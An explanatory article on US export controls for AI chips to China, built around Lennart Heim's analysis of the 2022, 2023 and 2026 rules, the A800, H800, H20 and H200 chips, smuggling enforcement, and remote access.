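# Lennart Heim's analysis of US AI chip export controls on China

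## The A800 and H800: why the October 2022 rule was rewritten a year later

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The rules depend on measurements of each chip, so changing a single number can affect whether a Chinese company may buy it. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, has analysed the rules since their first version, largely by comparing their limits with the specifications of actual chips.

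Lennart Heim led the work on governing computing power ("compute") at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Lawfare's profile lists him as a research fellow there. He then moved to RAND, an American policy research institute, where he led compute research in the Technology and Security Policy Center and held a professorship at the graduate school, according to Just Security's profile. He has since left RAND, and GovAI's profile lists him as an adjunct fellow.

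### What the rules measure

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. An AI model consists of billions of stored numbers, and making and using one both mostly involve multiplying grids of numbers. Making a model is called training, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the stored numbers until the model performs well. Deployment, or inference, means running the finished model, for users or to produce data.

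A chip's processing speed is the number of operations it can do per second, which manufacturers state in trillions. The speed depends on the length of the numbers it processes. A chip that can do 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can typically do about 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, because they are half as long.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which one chip exchanges data with others, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). It matters a great deal in training because no single chip can train a large model, so many chips must keep exchanging partial results. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory. It matters most in deployment, where the chip must reread much of the model for each new fragment of text.

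The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It keeps a list of sensitive goods that exporters need a licence to ship to restricted destinations. On 7 October 2022 it added advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them to that list. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The industry had some warning, because part of the policy had become public on 1 September, when news emerged of restrictions on the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD.

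In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation (including nuclear weapons design), intelligence work and surveillance. It also cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes it harder to tell which goods the military will end up using. A technical threshold is attractive here because it applies whoever the buyer is. BIS would review most licence applications for chips over the threshold under a presumption of denial.

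### The test of October 2022

A chip needed a licence for China under the 2022 rule only if it met both of these conditions:

- its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more; and
- its total rate of data transfer to and from other chips, adding both directions, came to 600 GB/s or more.

Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its working memory, did not count towards the 600 GB/s. The rule also covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, which ruled out selling a fast chip with a software lock that the customer could remove.

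There were two reasons to require both conditions. Training a large model takes many chips with fast links between them, so a chip with slow links should be less useful for it, and BIS did not want to interfere unduly with ordinary commercial trade. But a manufacturer could avoid the rule by making a chip that failed either condition, and could choose whichever change hurt its customers less.

Nvidia's A100, for years its main data-centre chip, only just met both thresholds. Its published speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, multiplied by 8 bits, gives 4,992, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia produced the A800 for China. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the A800's interconnect ran at 400 GB/s and that other key specifications were the same or virtually unchanged.

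Nvidia then modified the H100, the A100's much faster successor, in the same way and called the result the H800. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the H800's transfer rate was about half the H100's. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* put this at 300 GB/s, but that is half the A100's rate. The H100's rate is 900 GB/s, and the H800's is usually given as 400 GB/s.

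| Chip | Speed × bit length (line: 4,800) | Interconnect, GB/s (line: 600) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800's processing performance was more than three times the October 2022 threshold, but Nvidia could still sell the chip to China without a licence because it had reduced the interconnect bandwidth to below the rule's other threshold.

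The slower links probably didn't reduce performance much for Chinese buyers. Chips in a training cluster spend most of their time calculating, and engineers can arrange the work so that much of the data exchange happens during the calculations. In *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote that the A800 and H800 had "near identical performance in actual AI applications" to the chips they replaced, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on H800s.

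### An error that took a year to repair

Nvidia was open about what it was doing. A spokesperson told AI Business (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*) that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Both claims were true, and the sales were legal.

Heim thinks BIS meant to keep chips of this class out of China but wrote a test that failed to do so. By his account, the Commerce Department saw the problem within about a month and then took a year to fix it.

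Public dates support Heim's account, as far as they can. Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* (2022) appeared on 8 November, a month and a day after the rule. It quoted Nvidia as saying that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, which means either before the rule came out or, if Nvidia meant its own financial quarter, no more than about three weeks after it. It is harder to tell from outside when officials understood the problem, but they could read about it in the trade press from the week of 8 November.

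The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the replacement rule on 17 October 2023 and set it to take effect on 17 November. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS conceded that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", though it never used the word "error". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* more bluntly described the interconnect criterion as "too easy to game".

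Consultation accounted for some of the delay. BIS had asked whether a "broader or different scope of control" was needed, received 43 submissions on 78 topics, and worked through new chip parameters with its technical advisory committees. That may be a normal pace for a regulator, but Nvidia had needed only weeks to respond. BIS also understood the risk of waiting. When some companies complained that the 2022 rule took effect too quickly, it replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire chipmaking tools. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a year of legal A800 sales.

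If Heim is right about the cause, the episode is good evidence that the rule was poorly drafted and slowly fixed. But China did not face a well-drawn threshold during that year, so the episode is weak evidence about whether one would work.

### The thresholds of October 2023

The new rule dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Patel and colleagues noted that it also blocked Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X and MI300. Heim went through the new thresholds in a public thread the same day. The thresholds use two quantities, and BIS gave a formula for each.

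Total processing performance (TPP) is almost the same as the old speed measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps (D = A × B + C) the chip can perform per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS uses the chip's ordinary speed, not the doubled speed that data sheets often print for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

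Performance density is new:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or finer. Citing a Commerce Department briefing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) clarified that the whole area of such a die counts, including its on-chip caches, but separate stacks of memory beside it do not. A company cannot avoid the thresholds by splitting a powerful chip into weaker pieces on one circuit board, because they apply to the whole board.

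For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the tiers for exports to China are as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead |
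| anything lower | | None under these thresholds |

The notice procedure is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller notifies BIS before the first shipment under an order, BIS reviews the case with other agencies, and the seller learns on the twenty-fifth day whether the sale may go ahead. The exception does not cover military buyers or uses. CSET described it as an expedited licence and pointed out that nobody outside government knew what standard BIS would apply.

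### Why density, and what it catches

If BIS had kept only the TPP threshold of 4,800, a manufacturer could have designed a chip with a TPP of 4,700, given it links as fast as it liked, and sold four of them to a customer who wanted one H100. BIS said it added the density test because buyers could otherwise get round the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

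The alternative was simply to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600. CSET thought this would have been too broad, because it would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards that the government did not want to control. Performance density distinguishes newer chips from older ones, because a modern chip does more calculation per square millimetre, usually with less electricity.

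Nvidia's L4, for example, is a small data-centre card that companies mostly use to deploy AI models and process video. Nvidia's published figures, excluding the doubling for sparsity, put it at about 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second, on a die of about 294 mm².

TPP = 242 × 8 ≈ 1,940

Performance density = 1,940 ÷ 294 ≈ 6.6

The L4's TPP is well under half of the 4,800 line, so it would pass a test of speed alone. But its TPP exceeds 1,600 and its density exceeds 5.92, which puts it in the strictest tier. Nvidia can freely sell China the V100, its leading chip of 2017, even though that chip has a slightly higher TPP of about 2,000. The V100's die is about 815 mm², so its density is only 2.5. The two chips do about the same amount of raw calculation, but the V100 can draw about 300 watts and the L4 draws 72. Eight L4s match one H100 in raw speed with modest power use, and V100s would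 need roughly four times as much electricity as the L4s for the same calculation.

Patel and colleagues objected to this result, calling the L4 a chip "significantly under the bar that even China hawks want restricted". They have a point. The L4 has no dedicated high-speed link to other chips, and its memory bandwidth of 300 GB/s is a fraction of the A100's. Thousands of L4s training a large model would spend much of their time waiting for data, so the substitution that worried BIS is much less practical than the arithmetic suggests. But the natural way to exempt the L4 would be to bring back a test of interconnect speed, and Nvidia had just designed the A800 and H800 to pass such a test. BIS in effect accepted some overreach to get a rule that was harder to design around.

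Gaming cards raised a similar complaint. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for home computers, has a TPP of about 5,300, more than the A100. BIS dealt with these through a separate criterion, namely whether the company designs or markets the chip for data centres. CSET expected officials and lawyers to look at features such as high-bandwidth connectors and at the company's own advertising. If the chip is not meant for data centres, the treatment is much lighter:

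- with a TPP below 4,800, the chip falls outside these controls, whatever its density;
- with a TPP of 4,800 or more, it needs only the 25-day notice for China.

A seller had to notify BIS before shipping an RTX 4090 to China but, by CSET's reading, could send one to the British subsidiary of a Chinese company such as ByteDance without a licence. Patel and colleagues worried that even the smaller RTX 4080 might need permission because it performs 320 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,560, well within the exemption.

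The provision answers most of the complaint about gamers, but it oddly restricts the L4 more than the RTX 4090, which has nearly three times the TPP and a higher performance density. The RTX 4090 faces a notice period while the L4 faces a presumption of denial, only because Nvidia intended the two cards for different markets. BIS seems to have known that the boundary was rough, since it asked for comments on how to exclude more chips of little use for training large AI systems.

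### How much room was left

A week after the release, Patel and colleagues wrote that this time Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules". They said the density test would push the company back to something like the V100, and that it could not pad a chip with blank silicon because the regulation anticipated that.

The rule still lets a chipmaker lower a chip's density by disabling part of it, because the whole of a modern die counts towards the area, whether or not all of its circuits are in use. Only silicon from older processes is excluded. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside every tier if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die of about 750 mm². The H100's die measures 814 mm². Nvidia could therefore take a die of that size, switch off most of its processing power and sell the chip without a licence. It could also keep the fast interconnect and add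 as much memory bandwidth as it liked, since the 2023 thresholds counted neither. Nvidia took this approach with the H20, its next chip for China.

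## The H20 and H200: which chips the United States should sell to China

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule and introduced it in early 2024. The chip can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 mm², so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9. Those two numbers put it outside every tier of the rule for data-centre chips.

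| Tier | H20's TPP of 2,368 | H20's density of 2.9 | Does the tier apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP 4,800 or more | too low | irrelevant | No |
| TPP 1,600 or more, density 5.92 or more | high enough | too low | No |
| TPP 2,400 to 4,800, density 1.6 to 5.92 | too low by 32 | high enough | No |
| TPP 1,600 to 4,800, density 3.2 to 5.92 | high enough | too low | No |

The chip misses the 2,400 line by little more than 1%, so Nvidia gave up almost no speed that it could have kept.

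On 9 November, 23 days after BIS published the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that "to our surprise" Nvidia had found a way around the rule, contrary to SemiAnalysis's October prediction. Nvidia already had samples and planned mass production within a month. They also reported that the new chip ran language models over 20% faster than the H100, even though its processing speed is only about a seventh of the H100's.

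### How a slower chip can answer faster

The explanation is memory bandwidth. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), against 3.35 for the H100.

The chip rereads the model for each new token, or fragment of text, and does only about two operations with each number. A model of 70 billion 8-bit numbers, for example, takes up 70 gigabytes.

| Time per token, one user | H20 | H100 |
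|---|---|---|
| Reading the model from memory | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Doing the calculations | about 0.5 milliseconds | about 0.07 milliseconds |

Both chips spend nearly all their time reading, so the H20 wins by almost 20%.

This example makes the H20 look somewhat better than it is, because a chip that serves many users at once can read the model once for all of them but must do separate calculations for each. Here the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 300, so a busy provider would often do better with the H100. Long answers make memory matter more again, because the chip must also reread a record of each user's conversation, which grows with every token.

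Heim defended the April 2025 ban on the H20 in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast from August 2025. He said the chip had become more useful since companies released models that "think" at length before they reply. Developers also use the tokens from such models to train the next generation. Heim conceded that the H20 is not a great training chip, and that if the controls exist only to stop China training large models, they were still working. But he doubted that anyone could write a rule that precise while the uses of AI keep changing.

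### The memory ban

The H20 gets its bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The H20 uses six stacks, one more than the H100.

In December 2024 the United States banned sales of HBM to China as a separate part. This hurt Huawei, because its Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip at the time, relied on foreign HBM. But Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence. Each H20 contains six stacks of HBM, so a million of them would bring six million stacks into China. Heim considers this inconsistent with the ban.

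The charge is fair if the aim is to limit how much AI China can run, but weaker if the aim is to hold back Huawei, because a buyer cannot easily take the memory off a finished H20 and mount it on another chip. Heim recognised this difference when he told ChinaTalk that if he were running China, he would ask for HBM before H20s, because the memory would let Huawei build better chips, which might later compete with American ones abroad.

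### Banned in April, on sale again by August

The Biden administration left office without restricting the H20, although Heim says many officials wanted to. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 by sending "is-informed" letters, which notify a particular company that it now needs a licence for a product. Sending these letters is much faster than writing a new regulation. According to press reports that Heim cited, the letters limited memory bandwidth to 1.4 TB/s, and the H20 has nearly three times that. The limit covered the specification that Nvidia had used to get round the 2023 rule, and Heim called the ban "a big success".

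The halt in sales lasted about three months. In July the administration told Nvidia that it could resume sales, and in August it granted licences in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. The licence requirement stayed in force, so officials could stop approving sales at any time.

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that Huawei had a similar chip. The first claim has some merit on processing speed, since Heim himself puts the H20 about 14 times behind Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. But no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, and there were rumours of an H20E with newer memory and a bandwidth of 5 TB/s or more.

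The payment also bothered Heim, because the controls began as a national security measure and he did not see how money made up for weakening them. He said he would have accepted H20 sales in exchange for real security concessions.

### Heim's case against selling

Heim thinks people argue too much about how good each chip is and too little about how many China gets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips a year, while projections for H20 sales to China reached a million. Nvidia would therefore be selling China five times as many chips as Huawei could make. Heim said that if he could ask for one thing, it would be fewer chips.

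The comparison favors the H20 strongly for deployment and much less for training. A million H20s have about six times the combined memory bandwidth of 200,000 Ascend 910Cs. But the 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H20 only 148 trillion, so the two groups have roughly equal total computing power. Adding the H20s would still double China's supply of computing power for the year. Heim adds that Huawei's chips overheat and have poor software, which the specifications don't show.

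Heim was more worried by Trump's suggestion that Nvidia might sell China a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50% of its performance removed. AI chips improve so quickly that a cut of that size hardly matters. Heim argued that a chip trimmed by 15 to 50% still belongs to the current generation, and that a truly inferior chip would have to be several generations old and perhaps seven times slower. The B200, a leading Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so halving its performance would leave about 18,000, still more than the H100 has. Heim said such a chip would still be two or three times as good as Huawei's, though with the deepest cut it would be only about 1.4 times as fast as Huawei's 910C. Nvidia could also make millions of them.

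Heim's alternative is to rent the chips to Chinese companies, which could use them over the internet. This was legal at the time. Nvidia and the cloud company would still make money, and the United States could cut off a customer who turned out to be working for the military. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, however, the US government cannot tell who is using it, even if its owner is a private company such as Tencent. BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026.

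### The case for selling

Nvidia and the administration argued that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through the company's CUDA software, and moving a project to Huawei's software takes time and money. Every Nvidia chip sold in China also leaves Huawei with less revenue to spend on its next chip. Lutnick talked of getting China "addicted" to American technology. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang was still making the case in April 2026, when he told a podcast that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

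Heim calls the market-share argument fair and accepts that Huawei's software will be worse if fewer people use it. But he regards switching as a one-time effort, as it was for Google when it moved to its own chips. He also points out that China's chip factories improve whether or not Huawei sells AI chips, because they usually make smartphone processors first on each new manufacturing process. And Beijing considers a domestic chip industry an existential priority. He draws a comparison with Volkswagen, which sold cars in China for decades without preventing the rise of BYD.

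The smartphone point explains why manufacturing would advance anyway. It is weaker evidence that Huawei's AI chip designs and software would also advance, because those do need customers. Heim's better reply is that Huawei already had customers. Chinese cloud companies had seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again, so they were buying Huawei's chips in case it was banned again.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that China has less reason to risk a war over Taiwan if it depends on chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures for Nvidia. Heim replied, "I buy it on the margin." Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, thought a Chinese leader deciding whether to invade would think first about politics at home, the state of the army and whether America and Japan would fight, and that AI chips would come about twelfth. Chris Miller, author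 of a history of the chip industry, noted that AI chips are a small part of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China. Heim added that most Chinese companies can still have TSMC make almost anything except AI chips. China would therefore have a large stake in TSMC's factories even if it never bought another H20.

Heim's biggest concession was that nobody will care about H20s in five or six years, because chips will be so much better by then. If AI isn't decisive before that, the United States would lose little by selling now, taking the money and stopping later. Heim doesn't claim to know that this is wrong, but he thinks AI could plausibly become a very big deal within three or four years, and he would rather guard against that than assume it won't happen. Someone confident that AI will develop slowly could accept all his figures and still favour selling.

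### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that BIS would review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s.

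| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B200 cut by half | about 18,000 | 4.0 |
| **Limit of January 2026** | **21,000** | **6.5** |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8.0 |

Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration defended the sales by saying the chips were generations behind the latest technology. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, and the B200 is less than two and a half times as fast, so the gap is much smaller than Heim had asked for. The rule's limits would even allow a B200 at half speed. Its cap on quantity seems to prevent this, because sales of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of the sales of the same model for use in the United States. A Blackwell chip made only for China would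 have no American sales, so none could be sold to China.

Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports.

The rule came with many other conditions. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that military and other prohibited users will not get access to the chips, even remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The testing requirement also lets the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government can charge a 25% import tariff when each chip enters the United States for testing.

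*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so Alibaba is unlikely to report those services as customers. It was also hard to see how Nvidia could promise that American buyers would not wait longer, because SK Hynix had already sold all its HBM for 2026. IAPS added that the H200 has no remote off switch, and that threatening to refuse future sales would have little effect on a buyer that had just received hundreds of thousands of chips. Heim made the same argument for renting rather than selling a much less powerful chip.

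### How many chips the cap allows

Heim put the cap at about 1 million H200s and CNAS put it at 850,000. The difference lies in which sales they count. Nvidia had sold an estimated 2 million H200s worldwide, and half of that is Heim's million. CNAS assumed that 85% of them went to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

The rule counts only chips sold for use in the United States, so CNAS uses the right base for its calculation. Including AMD's MI325X, the other chip that qualifies for the tariff, CNAS's total is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s, more than twice what it estimates Chinese factories would produce in 2026.

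The precision is a bit misleading, though, because the 85% comes from America's share of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025. The share for this chip could easily differ by more than the gap between the two estimates. IAPS, which took its starting figure from CNAS, expected the cap to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first as American sales continued, while CNAS expected it to stay nearly flat.

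Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the approval rate of about one in four as a sign that officials were not approving everything. But the total is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, so officials may simply have approved chips until the allowance ran out. If so, the rate would be weak evidence of how carefully they checked the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, received over 30% of the total, although the Pentagon added some recipients to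 the list only after their approval.

### Beijing's resistance

Most of these chips have not reached mainland China, because Beijing would not let them in. In January, according to CNAS, Chinese customs officials were reportedly telling agents that the H200 was not permitted, and the government was telling companies not to buy it "unless necessary". In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal". James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

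By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. They clearly wanted more, since the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to over 6 million yuan.

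In August 2025 Schneider suspected that China's public complaints about the H20 were partly a bargaining tactic, and expected companies such as Alibaba to buy it anyway. But China's opposition to the H200 was sincere. This counts against the theory that sales create dependence, because the Chinese government foresaw the dependence and refused it, even though this did some harm to its own companies. It also means that the large influx of chips Heim feared did not arrive, but the United States can't take much credit for that, because it had approved nearly 900,000 of them.

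On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of the tariff revenue, that is about 80,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000 in Hong Kong unless Nvidia had not yet booked most of those as sales.

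Four days after Kress spoke, the Associated Press reported in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) that Scott Bessent had defended the existing limits. As of early December 2026, the United States still allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, but Nvidia does not plan to sell any.

Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to a weaker product. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Heim had expected something like this in August 2025, when he said that Nvidia could use cheaper graphics memory to stay under the 1.4 TB/s memory bandwidth threshold. He considered such a card much less worrying than the H20. But the thresholds limit each card's performance, not the number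 of cards China can buy.

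## Smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made for Huawei

Chinese companies also use computing power that the US government never approved for them. Some comes from smuggled chips and some from chips rented in other countries. A great deal comes from Huawei, which obtained millions of dies from TSMC in Taiwan despite the export rules.

### Smuggling and random inspections

In June 2023, eight months after the first chip rule, Heim, Tim Fist of CNAS and Jordan Schneider published a plan in Foreign Policy for enforcing it. ChinaTalk reprinted the plan as *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), which cited news reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. Reports also named China's main nuclear weapons laboratory and SenseTime, a blacklisted facial recognition company, among the organisations getting round the rules.

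BIS relied mostly on vetting buyers before shipment. But US officials had told CSIS that the Chinese and Russian militaries can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to discover what it did. Heim and his co-authors therefore wanted BIS to keep checking after the sale. Sellers would register each controlled chip under a unique number and report any resale, loss or destruction. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the registered owner still had them.

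The authors estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling the thousands of chips needed for a supercomputer. They estimated that the inspections would cost under $5 million a year, or at most $1,000 each.

The claim is easy to check. If a share *p* of all registered chips is missing, the chance that every one of 5,000 random inspections finds its chip in place is:

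(1 − p)^5,000

The chance of finding no gaps falls to 10% when *p* is about 0.00046, or 1 chip in 2,170. If about 920 of the 2 million chips on the register were missing, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. If 45,000 were missing, they would expect to find more than 100. The estimate is sound for a register of that size.

The register would be much larger today. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026. With 10 million chips on the register, 5,000 inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip only once about 4,600 were missing. BIS could fix this by doing several times as many inspections, which would still be cheap.

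A missing chip is also not proof of smuggling. If honest owners lost one chip in a thousand, inspectors would find about five missing chips a year even without smuggling, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Inspectors would also need access to data centres abroad, and the register would not cover chips that reached China before it existed. The biggest limitation is that an inspection shows where a chip is, not who uses it, so a chip in Malaysia would pass every inspection even if a Chinese military contractor were renting it over the internet.

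### Checking location by software

Software could do part of the inspectors' work. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) described the Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to require a location check on export-controlled chips. Like the 2023 inspections, the check is meant to show whether a chip is still where it should be, but software can check every chip instead of a sample.

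The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia has developed software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its network messages. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 500 kilometres each way, so the chip is not in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because a busy network also causes delay.

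Nvidia made the software optional, which is a serious weakness because a smuggler has no reason to install it. Voluntary checks could still help honest owners clear themselves, leaving inspectors with fewer chips to visit.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair

AI Frontiers estimated that tens of thousands of AI chips are smuggled into China each year. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted four federal cases since 2025 in which prosecutors described shell companies and false paperwork used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, so the cases are consistent with that estimate. Jensen Huang said on a trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* said that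 all the evidence pointed to diversion and that vendors at a Shenzhen market openly sold H100s.

A larger case became public in November 2026. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. The case drew wide attention when Huang stepped down after disclosing an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gave the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 federal agents visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

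Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. The department was then finishing a rule on rented chips, which could help it answer such criticism, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The Information also reported that Alice Huang's ties to Jensen Huang made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 230,000 chips, several times the highest estimate of smuggled chips when Heim wrote about smuggling.

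The government has not confirmed this. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said on 29 November that controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached Chinese hands (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Fifteen security and AI policy experts, including a former inspector general of the CIA, have asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after it had evidence of smuggling (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

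The 2023 plan might have helped here. If a company owns 100,000 of the 5 million chips on a register, 5,000 random inspections a year will include about 100 of its chips, even if nobody suspects the company. Agents visited Megaspeed only after about a year of investigation. But if the chips stayed outside China and Chinese customers used them remotely, inspectors would have found every chip where it was supposed to be.

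### Renting

In 2023 even blacklisted companies could legally rent the chips they could not buy. Schneider and colleagues gave the example of iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company that rented restricted Nvidia chips through the cloud even though the United States had blacklisted it over human rights abuses. They wrote that using a chip this way differed little in practice from owning it.

They nevertheless opposed a general ban, because Chinese customers could move to cloud companies outside the United States, which Washington had no workable way to control, and American companies would lose the business for nothing. American providers could also screen their customers, so the authors proposed identity checks modelled on banking rules, with the strictest checks for customers who wanted thousands of restricted chips at once. If Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad refused to cooperate,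 the United States could restrict their chip purchases.

The law changed little for almost three years. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted in January 2026 that BIS did not consider cloud services exports. The House had just voted 369–22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access directly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported resistance from industry and foreign governments, which were wary of such a broad new power over an international service.

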